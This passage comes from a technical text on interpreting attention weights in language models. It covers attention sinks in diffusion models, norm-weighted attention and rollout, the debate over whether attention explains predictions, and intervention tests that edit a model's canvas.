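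The results also depend on which layer the attention weights come from. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared layers 0 and 31 of a diffusion model and found that the tokens that received the most attention were at clearly different positions. In *Beyond Fully Random Masking*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used attention to set the order in which Dream learned to fill gaps during training. Dream then solved 48.8% of a set of competition math problems when the weights came from the first layer, 52.5% with a middle layer and 53.7% with the last. The last layer was therefore the most useful of the three for this training method, but it may not give the most accurate account of how Dream writes.

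Adding up a token's attention over all the steps hides how it changed during the run. A token that draws 60% of the attention in the first half and none in the second has the same average as one that draws 30% throughout. Adding up the attention each token receives also hides which positions it came from. In some of the deepest layers of LLaDA, Rulli and colleagues found heads in which the masked slots attended to one token and the filled slots to another, but the totals would show only that two tokens received a lot of attention.

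### Attention sinks

In many attention maps, the brightest column belongs to a token with almost no meaning, such as a comma or the marker that opens every text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little to the task. According to this survey, the first token in LLaMA and other widely used language models often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads.

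The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head must always read from some position. Suppose a head is useful only at verbs. Everywhere else, it changes the hidden state least when most of its weight falls on a position whose vector is close to zero. If that position has a score of 4 and two others have scores of 0, the weights are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

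*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task it considers, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at one "trigger" position and zero everywhere else. Away from the trigger, a one-layer model without a sink would put some of its attention weight on ordinary tokens, so its output could be near zero only if it shrank their vectors to near zero. But it would have to use the same shrunken vectors at the trigger, where it could no longer recover their average. To do the task almost perfectly, the model must therefore put almost all its weight on the opening marker when it is away from the trigger.

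For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add up to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no sink. The task is artificial, but it resembles what some real heads do. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the opening marker.

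The number of sinks a study finds depends on its threshold. The weights from each position add up to 1, so positions also receive an average total of 1. Su and colleagues mention a threshold of 1,000 times the average, which no token in a text of 500 tokens could reach. Rulli and colleagues require a score at least 3 above the average of the other tokens. Their printed formula divides each total by the length of the text, so no score could exceed 1. They presumably applied the threshold to the undivided totals, in which case a token would need only about four times the average.

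### Sinks that move between steps

In a left-to-right model, the sink usually stays on the first token, the only one that every position can attend to. In a diffusion model, every position can attend to every other. Rulli and colleagues tracked the sinks in three diffusion models, separately for each head and layer, and found that many sinks move. In LLaDA, a sink often stays in place for several steps and then vanishes. In Dream, sinks often start at the rightmost masked slot and shift left. In MMaDA, a multimodal model built on LLaDA, sinks mostly stay in place.

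The sinks move partly because many of them are mask tokens, and a mask disappears when the program fills its slot. Mask tokens made up 37% of the sinks in LLaDA and 32% in Dream. *DAWN* (2026) also shows a sink shifting between steps within one layer of LLaDA, though most of the sinks in its samples were punctuation marks or special tokens.

Dai and colleagues averaged over heads and found a similar drift, which they call attention floating. In one example, the most-read position in the first layer was around 17 until step 14, then 34, and then 46 after step 26. The most-read tokens took a smaller share of attention than the opening marker takes in Llama and Qwen, two families of left-to-right models. About 2% of them were masks, compared with the 37% that Rulli and colleagues found in LLaDA. The difference in method may explain this, because averaging over heads weakens a sink that only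 a few heads share.

In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) added up the attention from every layer and head. At each step they calculated the average position of the sinks, weighted by the attention each received, and then measured how much this average varied over the run. It varied orders of magnitude more in LLaDA and Dream than in two left-to-right models. The measure can exaggerate movement, though. If two equal sinks are at positions 10 and 50 and the second fades, the average drops from 30 to 10 although neither sink has moved.

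Rulli and colleagues also tested what happens when the model can't use its sinks. At each step they blocked all attention to the tokens that had been the strongest sinks one step earlier. The table gives the share of school math problems solved:

| Sinks blocked | Dream | LLaDA | MMaDA | Llama 3.1 8B (left-to-right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% | 53% | 2% |
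| 5 | 78% | 73% | 54% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 37% | 1% |

The paper describes the loss from blocking one sink as under 1%, but Dream lost three points. On programming problems, blocking one sink didn't lower any diffusion model's score, while Llama's score fell from 66% to zero.

The diffusion models can clearly work without particular sink tokens, but it is less clear whether they can work without any sinks. If a sink moved between two steps, the researchers blocked the old position and left the new one open. Softmax also redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, one of which may become the new sink. Rulli and colleagues suggest another reason for the small losses. Blocking a sink may make the model less confident about the tokens that depended on it, so that the program waits to commit them. They did not test this.

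### Stable patterns and moving sinks

In June 2026, Deng and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. In Dream, each token attended to a small set of others that stayed largely the same from step to step, and LLaDA behaved similarly. The researchers examined only the final layer's attention, averaged over heads, and judged the stability by eye from plots of a few randomly chosen steps and tokens.

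Averaging over heads can't fully explain the difference, because Myrzakhan and colleagues combined all the heads and still found drift. The choice of layer may explain more of it. The clearest movement Dai and colleagues describe is in the first layer, and Rulli and colleagues found that LLaDA has fewer sinks in its deeper layers, though some of those sinks also move.

The studies also measured different things. Deng and colleagues tracked where each token attends, while the sink studies looked for the positions that receive the most attention overall. Suppose slot 5 always gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and its neighbors, and 0.3 to a sink that moves from slot 10 to slot 40. Most of slot 5's attention stays in the same place even though the sink moves, so the reports are compatible on this point.

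They do disagree about the bright columns in the final layer, which Deng and colleagues also call stable. Four plotted steps of Dream are too few to settle the disagreement. That would require calculating both measures for every layer and step of the same runs.

Deng and colleagues also combined weights and snapshots in a single score. When the program committed a token, they summed its attention to the slots already filled. Tokens with higher scores were less likely to lose probability later. Timing explains part of this, since a token committed late has more filled slots to attend to and fewer remaining steps in which its probability can fall. Comparing only tokens committed at the same step would remove the effect of timing.

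They then used the score to choose which slot to fill next. Among tokens with a probability above 0.9, Dream's program picked the one with the highest score instead of the most probable one. Accuracy on competition math rose from 16.8% to 21.2% with a canvas of 128 tokens, and from 13.0% to 15.2% with 512. So the weights help identify slots that are ready to fill, but because tokens attend mainly to their neighbors, a rule that just counted filled neighbors might work equally well.

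### A weight is not a contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues write a head's output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight on position j, and f(x_j) is the vector from that position after the head has transformed it. A large weight on a tiny vector adds very little. They therefore proposed measuring the length (the norm) of α_ij f(x_j), which is called norm-weighted attention.

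They tried it on BERT, an older transformer that reads in both directions. Its heads put large weights on the marker that separates passages, but the marker's vectors were small. The larger the weight, the smaller the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), while ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). In the translation experiment, using norms instead of weights lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%.

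Diffusion models show the same pattern. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 others. In LLaDA, the vectors averaged 2.36 in length at the sinks and 7.60 at the other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. They measured the vectors before the head's last transformation, which can change the lengths.

With invented numbers of about this size, the reading for slot 5 at step 4 could look like this:

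| On the canvas before step 4 | "she" | "closed" | "the" | "door" | "slowly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Length of vector | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Weight × length | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Here "the" is a sink. It has half of the weight, but "closed" adds twice as much to the result.

A vector's norm can also overstate its importance. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

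Zhang and colleagues also tried to keep the sink in one place. They added a token that attends only to itself and that every other token can read. After training with it, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered 55.5% of a set of easy science questions correctly, up from 44.7%, and one with 1.5 billion went from 65.5% to 68.2%. A fixed sink would also make attention maps easier to read, because readers could leave out the same column at every step. Gated attention, which lets a head turn down its own output, also reduces sinks, but in the larger model it lowered the score to 53.0%.

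### Deeper layers and attention rollout

An attention weight, even when multiplied by the right norm, applies to a position and not to a word. In the first layer, the vector at slot 2 represents "closed" and its place in the sentence. By the tenth layer, earlier layers have mixed in information from "she", "door" and the prompt, so a weight of 0.7 on slot 2 applies to the whole mixture.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace such mixtures back to the input. Rollout averages each layer's table of weights A with the identity matrix I, because each position also carries its own state forward, and multiplies the results:

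R = (A_L + I)/2 × … × (A_1 + I)/2

Suppose slot 5 gives a weight of 0.8 to slot 2 and 0.2 to itself in layer 1, then reads only itself in layer 2. The layer 2 weights show no link to slot 2. Rollout changes the layer 1 weights to 0.4 and 0.6 and leaves the layer 2 weights at 0 and 1, so it assigns 40% of slot 5's final state to slot 2.

Rollout assumes that tokens combine in proportion to the attention weights, which ignores the sizes of the vectors and everything that happens between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as an approximation of how the hidden states develop. Sinks make the problem worse. If every other position gives 0.6 of its attention to a sink that attends only to itself, rollout moves 30% of the remaining share to the sink at each layer. After ten layers, it would attribute about 97% of each of those positions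 to a token that contributed almost nothing.

Rollout remains popular, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. It has performed less well on text generators. *AtMan* (2023) compared it with a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a test of finding the relevant words in a passage, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 and the suppression method 73.7. *AtMan* also introduced the suppression method, and it had to adapt rollout, which was designed for classifiers. But *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also warns that rollout can produce noisy or diffuse maps in deep models.

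Norm-weighted attention has had more influence on later methods. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes two that build on the same decomposition, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI combines the contributions across layers in a way similar to rollout. DecompX includes the computations between attention layers and carries the separate vectors through the whole model. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), decomposition methods still tend to simplify, for example by treating the attention weights as constants. Methods that do this miss the effect a word has by changing where the model attends.

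On a canvas, these methods each cover one step at a time. Multiplying attention tables can't account for what happens between steps, when the program draws tokens and commits some of them.

### Attention on false claims

Attention weights can still support a modest claim if the study is careful. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten left-to-right models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often answered no when X was false, apparently because they checked whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

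For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt, averaged it over all heads and layers, and calculated the share that fell on the claim. The share was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. It was 7.1% against 3.8% in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B and 2.2% against 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

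A longer claim has more tokens that can receive attention, and it might also be harder. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression that included the number of tokens in the claim. The difference remained significant in the same nine models, so length alone doesn't explain it.

This is good evidence that attention to the claim is correlated with wrong answers on this test, but it doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. For instance, some claims may be more obviously false, which could both attract attention and prompt the model to object. When the researchers weakened the attention to the claim, accuracy clearly improved in only one model.

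The average over heads also doesn't show which part of the model changed. Perhaps more heads were active on these questions and put less weight on sinks, so every other part of the prompt gained attention. Measuring the share of attention on the instructions as well would test this. Because the study used weights without norms, it doesn't show how much information about the claim reached the answer.

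### Presenting weights and snapshots together

1. Choose the heads, layers, steps and sink threshold before looking at the sentence to be explained, and state them next to the plot.
2. Place the weights of each step between the snapshots before and after it. Label them with the tokens on the canvas at that moment, and correct for any shift in position, as in Dream.
3. Show some individual heads beside an average, and some separate steps beside a total.
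4. Mark the sinks, and show the map a second time without them.
5. For read weights, give the weight multiplied by the length of the vector as well as the weight.
6. Repeat the measurement on many texts, with a comparison that could prove the reading wrong, such as the attention on an unrelated phrase of the same length.
7. Describe the result as what the network read or wrote at a given step. Write "because" only after an intervention has supported it.

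## Whether attention weights explain what the model wrote

If an attention map for "quietly" has its largest weight on "closed", the model may or may not have written "quietly" because of "closed". In 2019 researchers began to test whether attention weights explain a model's output in this way, and they disagreed about the results. Most of the early experiments used classifiers, programs that read a text and output a label, such as whether a movie review is positive.

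The typical classifier in these experiments reads the text with two recurrent networks, one running forwards and one backwards. The combined hidden state h_i at each position can therefore carry information about the whole text. A single layer of read attention gives each position a weight α_i, and the program averages the hidden states:

h_α = Σ_i α_i h_i

An output layer turns this average into a probability. This is about the simplest case in which attention could explain a prediction, because there is only one set of weights and one output.

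### Agreement with other measures of importance

If a large weight means that a word matters, changing the word should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with two direct measures of that change. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and runs the model again. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by each of the two measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which was used above for commit order.

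They also tested a simpler model that processes every word separately, with no recurrent network. These are some of the average correlations:

| Task | Recurrent model: attention and gradient | Recurrent model: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sports posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
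| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement. A weight on position 7 applies to the seventh word in the simpler model, but in the recurrent model it applies to a hidden state that other words have also shaped, so a heatmap drawn over the words can mislead.

They didn't assume that the gradient or leave-one-out measured a word's true importance. They also acknowledged that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose nearly random ranking could lower the correlation between these measures and attention. But this noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out, which on average was still more than 0.2 higher than either measure's correlation with attention.

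### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then asked whether the model would have made the same prediction with different attention weights. In one negative movie review, the largest weight was on "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

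Different attention weights can give the output layer the same number. Suppose the hidden states at three positions would push the output by −4, −2 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of −2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0.

To find such weights systematically, they searched for the set that differed most from the original while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose difference from the original was close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis and moving the weight off them changed the prediction.

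From this, Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. They left open whether the model would ever produce the alternative weights.

### Weights that a trained model could produce

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) mainly criticizes how Jain and Wallace found their alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, which gave the search a lot of freedom. An average movie review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

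Their own test was to train a whole second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. For each text, training minimized

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. On movie reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a similar difference in attention dropped from 0.775 to 0.690. So on movie reviews, at least, a trained model can reach very different weights without losing accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the weights are easy to manipulate but thought the earlier search had exaggerated how easy.

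They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On notes from patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between models. Since retraining alone changes the weights that much, it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these notes. On short movie-review sentences, the weights stayed fairly similar.

In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately and had to combine the words using those weights. The table shows F1 scores for the original classifiers and for this simple model:

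| Task | Classifier, learned attention | Classifier, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original classifier's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short movie-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

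In three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful to the simple model than the adversary's. In every task, they were also more useful than the weights the simple model learned for itself. The original weights are therefore far from arbitrary and tend to pick out informative words.

That is weaker than showing that the classifier relied on those words. The adversary may have moved information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and read it there. Its weights would then correctly show which position it used, but they would not help a model that receives only the word "was". Weights score well on the test if they point at informative words, whether or not the classifier got its information from those words.

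Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a related test on translation. They calculated importance maps from a trained translation model and fed them into the attention of a new one. With maps from Marian-MT, attention maps were among the three most useful of eight kinds of map, and the best maps raised the German-to-English score by up to 20 points. With maps from a larger model, mBART, attention maps lowered the German-to-English score in three of the four ways of combining them with the new model's own attention. The researchers calculated the maps with the target translation already known, so a map can give the new model hints about the answer. The gains show that attention contains information about the translation, but they don't show how the first model produced it.

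The adversarial method may also work less well outside classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention weights on either question answering or natural language inference, which is judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Whether the model needs its attention

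The first two columns of scores in the table show another test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers that gave every position the same weight. This lowered the score by only 0.023 on movie reviews and by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. If a model does almost as well with equal weights, its predictions can't depend much on the learned ones, so shuffling them reveals little about attention in models that do depend on it.

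Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, applied the test to more demanding tasks. They set all attention weights equal, either throughout training and use or only when running a model trained with normal attention. The translation rows give BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, and the other rows give accuracy in percent.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights only when run |
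|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Translation (News Commentary) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

They explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is really a gate. In the classifier, the score of position i is

score_i = c · tanh(W h_i + b)

where c, W and b don't change after training. Apart from the effect of the softmax, the weight depends only on the hidden state at that position, so the layer just turns each hidden state up or down. In translation, the score also depends on the state of the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output. That state changes with every word, and so do the weights. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that the weights reflect the model's reasoning in the second case but not in the first.

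The argument explains why classifiers can do without attention, but its conclusion is too strong in two ways. The 6-point loss on movie reviews shows that a gate still affects the result. And a large loss doesn't prove that the weights explain anything. In the inference task, the model has to compare two sentences, but by the paper's equations the second sentence reaches the output only through the attention weights. Equal weights cut it off completely, and the resulting accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would give.

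The translation scores are better evidence, because the decoder keeps its own state and the words it has already written. With equal weights, it receives the same average of the source sentence at every step, so it has to track for itself what it has translated. A model trained with equal weights still scored 20.9. Most of the further drop in the last column comes from giving a trained model weights it never learned to use.

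Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For movie reviews, people judged the original weights meaningful in 84% of cases. They rarely judged the shuffled weights meaningful, but 84% of the predictions made with those weights were still correct. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, only 24% of predictions were correct after shuffling. The movie-review weights are a good example of a plausible explanation that isn't needed to produce the output.

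Transformers don't fit this division between tasks. When the researchers shuffled the attention weights in BERT, performance fell substantially even on classification. The gate argument doesn't apply to transformers because each position computes its own weights over all the others.

### Changing the attention for one translated word

Setting attention weights equal throughout a translation can cause errors that build up from word to word. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, instead changed the weights for one word at a time and left the rest of the translation unchanged. In one sentence, their model translated the German "verfügbar" as "accessible", with most of its attention on "verfügbar". When they removed all attention from that word and put most of it on "alle" ("everyone"), the model still chose "accessible".

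For every word in the test translations, the researchers changed the attention weights in three separate ways: they shuffled them so that a different position had the largest weight, made them all equal, and removed the largest one. They counted how often the model still produced the same word.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
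| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Only the largest kept | 71% | 83% |
| All removed | 9% | 0% |

The researchers counted punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker as function words, along with words such as "the" and "of". The decoder can often predict these from what it has already written. Content words such as "accessible" depend more on the source sentence, and almost four-fifths of them changed under all three alternatives. When the model could read only the position with the largest weight, it still produced 83% of the content words. So "accessible" isn't typical, and for most content words the largest weight is on a position that the model uses.

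Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention alone can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions. Their percentages are minimums, because they tried only a few of the possible alternative weights, but the model might never produce the weights they tried. Another possible explanation for the "accessible" example is that the model still used "verfügbar", but through the hidden state at "alle". "Alle" comes directly before "verfügbar", and the encoder reads in both directions, so that hidden state may also carry information about "verfügbar".

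Attention was also a poor guide to where a sentence ends. The model kept the end-of-sentence marker in 94% of cases. The researchers suggest that the model tracks length in its hidden state, and they advise against using attention to find out why a translation stops early.

### Predicting the effect of removing words

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how the dispute moved researchers from looking at attention to intervening on it. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that such interventions are necessary. In their 2019 paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more narrowly that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and they offer tests based on retraining.

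An intervention can also show how to use the weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to predict how much less likely a language model's answer would become if part of its prompt were missing. The average over all heads did this well for some models and badly for others. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient θ:

score of a token = Σ_heads θ_head × (attention from the answer to that token)

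The coefficients for a model were fitted to the measured effects of removing random parts of the prompt, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. On new prompts, the scores predicted the effects of removals about as well as a method that makes many removals for every prompt.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal by a kicker in a football report. One attention head put its weight on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances the report gives for that kicker. Two other heads put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report, and the average over all heads gave the top score to an apparently arbitrary token. The weights contain information about what the model used, but it took 64,000 runs with parts removed to learn which heads to trust.

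Methods that trace attention through the layers without such fitting can fail badly. *RIFT* (2026) found that one of them, attention flow, ranked the tokens exactly from first to last, whatever they were, in 383 of 384 prompts for Qwen3 models. RIFT's own method scores each token by the strongest single route of attention from it to the answer. It predicted the effect of replacing tokens better than attention flow and rollout in every comparison. Measuring contributions, as described in the previous section, also works better than using raw weights. In every model tested in *Contribution Weights* (2026), contributions were better than raw attention at identifying the tokens whose removal mattered most.

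These methods predict the effect of removing a word from the prompt, but they don't show that attention carried that effect. To show that, researchers would have to change the attention itself.

### Raising the attention on function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made such a change in July 2026. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays that carry information across a sentence. If so, more attention to these words should help a model use earlier text. They added a number δ to the score of every such token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax:

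weight_j ∝ exp(score_j + δ)

With δ at 2, the highest value they tried, attention to function words five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. The effect on behavior varied:

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 worse at long ones, about zero overall |

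Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than causing it. They think function words matter because of the information in those words' hidden states. They had found earlier that adding commas at clause boundaries disturbed GPT-2's predictions less than adding random words did. An added comma brings a new hidden state, whereas extra attention to an existing comma doesn't directly add anything to that comma's hidden state.

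The evidence for this is thin. The LLaMA results come from only two seeds per model, and the researchers call the harm preliminary. The largest harm occurred with δ at 0.1, which multiplies a token's share relative to the others by only about 1.1. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the missing benefit matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. The paper reports the effects as points of "degradation" but gives a formula for this only in terms of attention weights, so it is hard to judge how much the behavior changed.

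Even the confirmed increase is surprisingly small. If a head gave 10% of its attention to function words, a δ of 2 would raise this to 45%, but the average rise was only 16 to 24%. For OPT, the starting value of 0.0113 equals the paper's average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included more than function words.

The paper's second argument comes from a test in which models had to recall one of several facts. From 80 tokens away, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what one would predict from attention. But LLaMA's attention falls off faster with distance than OPT's, so one would expect it to score lower if attention mattered.

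The experiment is still a useful warning against assuming that more attention to a word means more influence. It doesn't rule out that particular heads matter, because it changed all of them at once, and helpful and harmful effects could have canceled out. Finding no effect is also informative only if the measure had room to change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives the example of an arithmetic test on which GPT-2 small already scored 0%, so no damage to the model could lower its score.

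### Applying the tests to AUTR's write attention

All of these studies examined read attention. Shah and colleagues did not run such tests on AUTR's write weights, so what follows is an inference from the model's equations.

Very different read weights can produce the same prediction because a classifier reduces a whole text to one number. AUTR's write weights are much more constrained. Each slot holds 300 numbers, which are a weighted sum of up to 40 vectors, one for the content the network wrote at each step. If none of those vectors is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of weights gives exactly that slot. But if two steps wrote nearly the same content, moving weight from one to the other would hardly change the slot, so it would mean little which of the two had more weight.

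The finished words depend less on the write weights than the canvas does, because the readout also uses the latent vector and the earlier words, and a small change to a slot often leaves the most likely word the same. Shuffling the write weights might therefore leave the sentence unchanged. This would show that the sentence didn't depend on the exact weights, but the original weights would still be a correct record of how the canvas changed.

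Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to such a test. AUTR computes both the write weights and the new content from the same hidden state, so a trained model can't freely combine the weights of one step with the content of another. Shuffling could also give a slot a total weight above 1, which the gate prevents. And because the canvas feeds into the next hidden state, a different write at step 10 would normally change all the later writes, so a test that changes one weight and keeps those writes the same creates a canvas that AUTR could not have produced.

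In the fixed-rule trial described earlier, the network overwrote everything at the last step. That trial partly answers whether the model needs its attention, but we have no score for that version, so we don't know how much the gate improves the sentences.

The write weights can't show why the network wrote what it did. Suppose AUTR writes content for "quietly" to slot 5 with a weight of 0.8. The network computes that content from its hidden state, which depends on the latent vector, the previous hidden state and all 40 slots of the canvas. The hidden state update uses no attention weights over the slots, so no number in the record shows whether "closed" in slot 2 had any influence. The readout has read weights over earlier words, but the latent vector fixes them before any word exists, so they can't show a response to "closed" either.

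The two kinds of weights therefore support different claims:

| Question | AUTR's write weights | Read weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which slots changed at this step? | Yes, exactly | No |
| How much of the old content did the network replace? | Yes, exactly | No |
| Which positions did the new content draw on? | No | They suggest candidates, which need testing |
| Why did the network write this content? | No | No, unless an intervention supports the link |
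| Would the final word have been different? | Only after changing the canvas and running the model on | Only after changing the attention or the input |

Diffusion language models have read weights but no write weights, and none of the studies in this section tested one. They are transformers, so shuffling their attention would probably make them perform much worse, as it did with BERT. But their deeper layers mix information from several words into each position, as the previous section explained, so a large weight is as hard to tie to a single word as it is in the recurrent classifiers.

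## Testing a reading by changing the memory

To test a reading, a researcher turns it into a prediction, changes the canvas partway through a run and lets the model finish. In the invented run that ended in "she closed the door quietly", replacing "closed" with "slammed" after step 3 should make "quietly" less common if the verb led to the adverb. The prediction should also cover what won't change, because an edit that alters every word in the sentence may simply have disrupted the model.

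### Four edits and their controls

| Edit | Example | Question | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | Blank out "closed" | Does the model need this word? | Blank out a different slot |
| Restore | Put "closed" back into a run that had "slammed" | Is this word enough to bring "quietly" back? | Restore a different slot |
| Swap | Insert the verb from another run | Does the text follow the new verb? | Insert a verb from a run that also ended in "quietly" |
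| Shuffle | Keep the words but change their order | Does the arrangement matter? | Insert a fluent text with other content |

Every edit also needs a comparison run without the edit, using the same random numbers. A swap is usually the most informative edit because a researcher can predict a particular new word. Swapping in "slammed", for example, should lead to something like "loudly", which random damage would rarely produce.

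Erasing something from the memory tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose the canvas contains both "closed" and "softly", and either is enough to make the model write "quietly". Erasing one then changes nothing, because the other remains. If the model instead needs both words, restoring only one has no effect. A word may therefore matter even when a single edit to it changes nothing. Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other parts of a model made up for about 70% of what a disabled part had contributed.

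Replacing a model's internal states tests for different information depending on where the new states come from. To find where a model stores the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers can copy in states from "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. States from an Italian translation of the original prompt would show where the model stores the language. Setting the states to zero would remove both kinds of information.

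*Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* (2026) includes an erase test on LLaDA with school math problems. The program filled the canvas with a known solution, choosing the next slots by LLaDA's confidence. When LLaDA was about to predict the right token, masking the tokens added one step earlier made 37.3% of these predictions wrong. When LLaDA was about to predict a wrong token, revealing a single token from the following step corrected 51.2% of the predictions.

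LLaDA's predictions therefore depend heavily on very recent changes to the canvas. But the first test used only correct predictions and the second only wrong ones, so any change had to go in the expected direction. The paper gives no figures for hiding or revealing the same number of tokens elsewhere, a comparison that would show whether those particular tokens mattered.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses such a placebo in a study of written reasoning. It replaces the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, then repeats the test at an equal number of random positions and averages the results over several draws. The study measures how far the answer's probability falls and counts any rise as zero. Random noise alone would therefore produce a positive average, and the placebo gives a rough estimate of its size.

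### Edits that mislead

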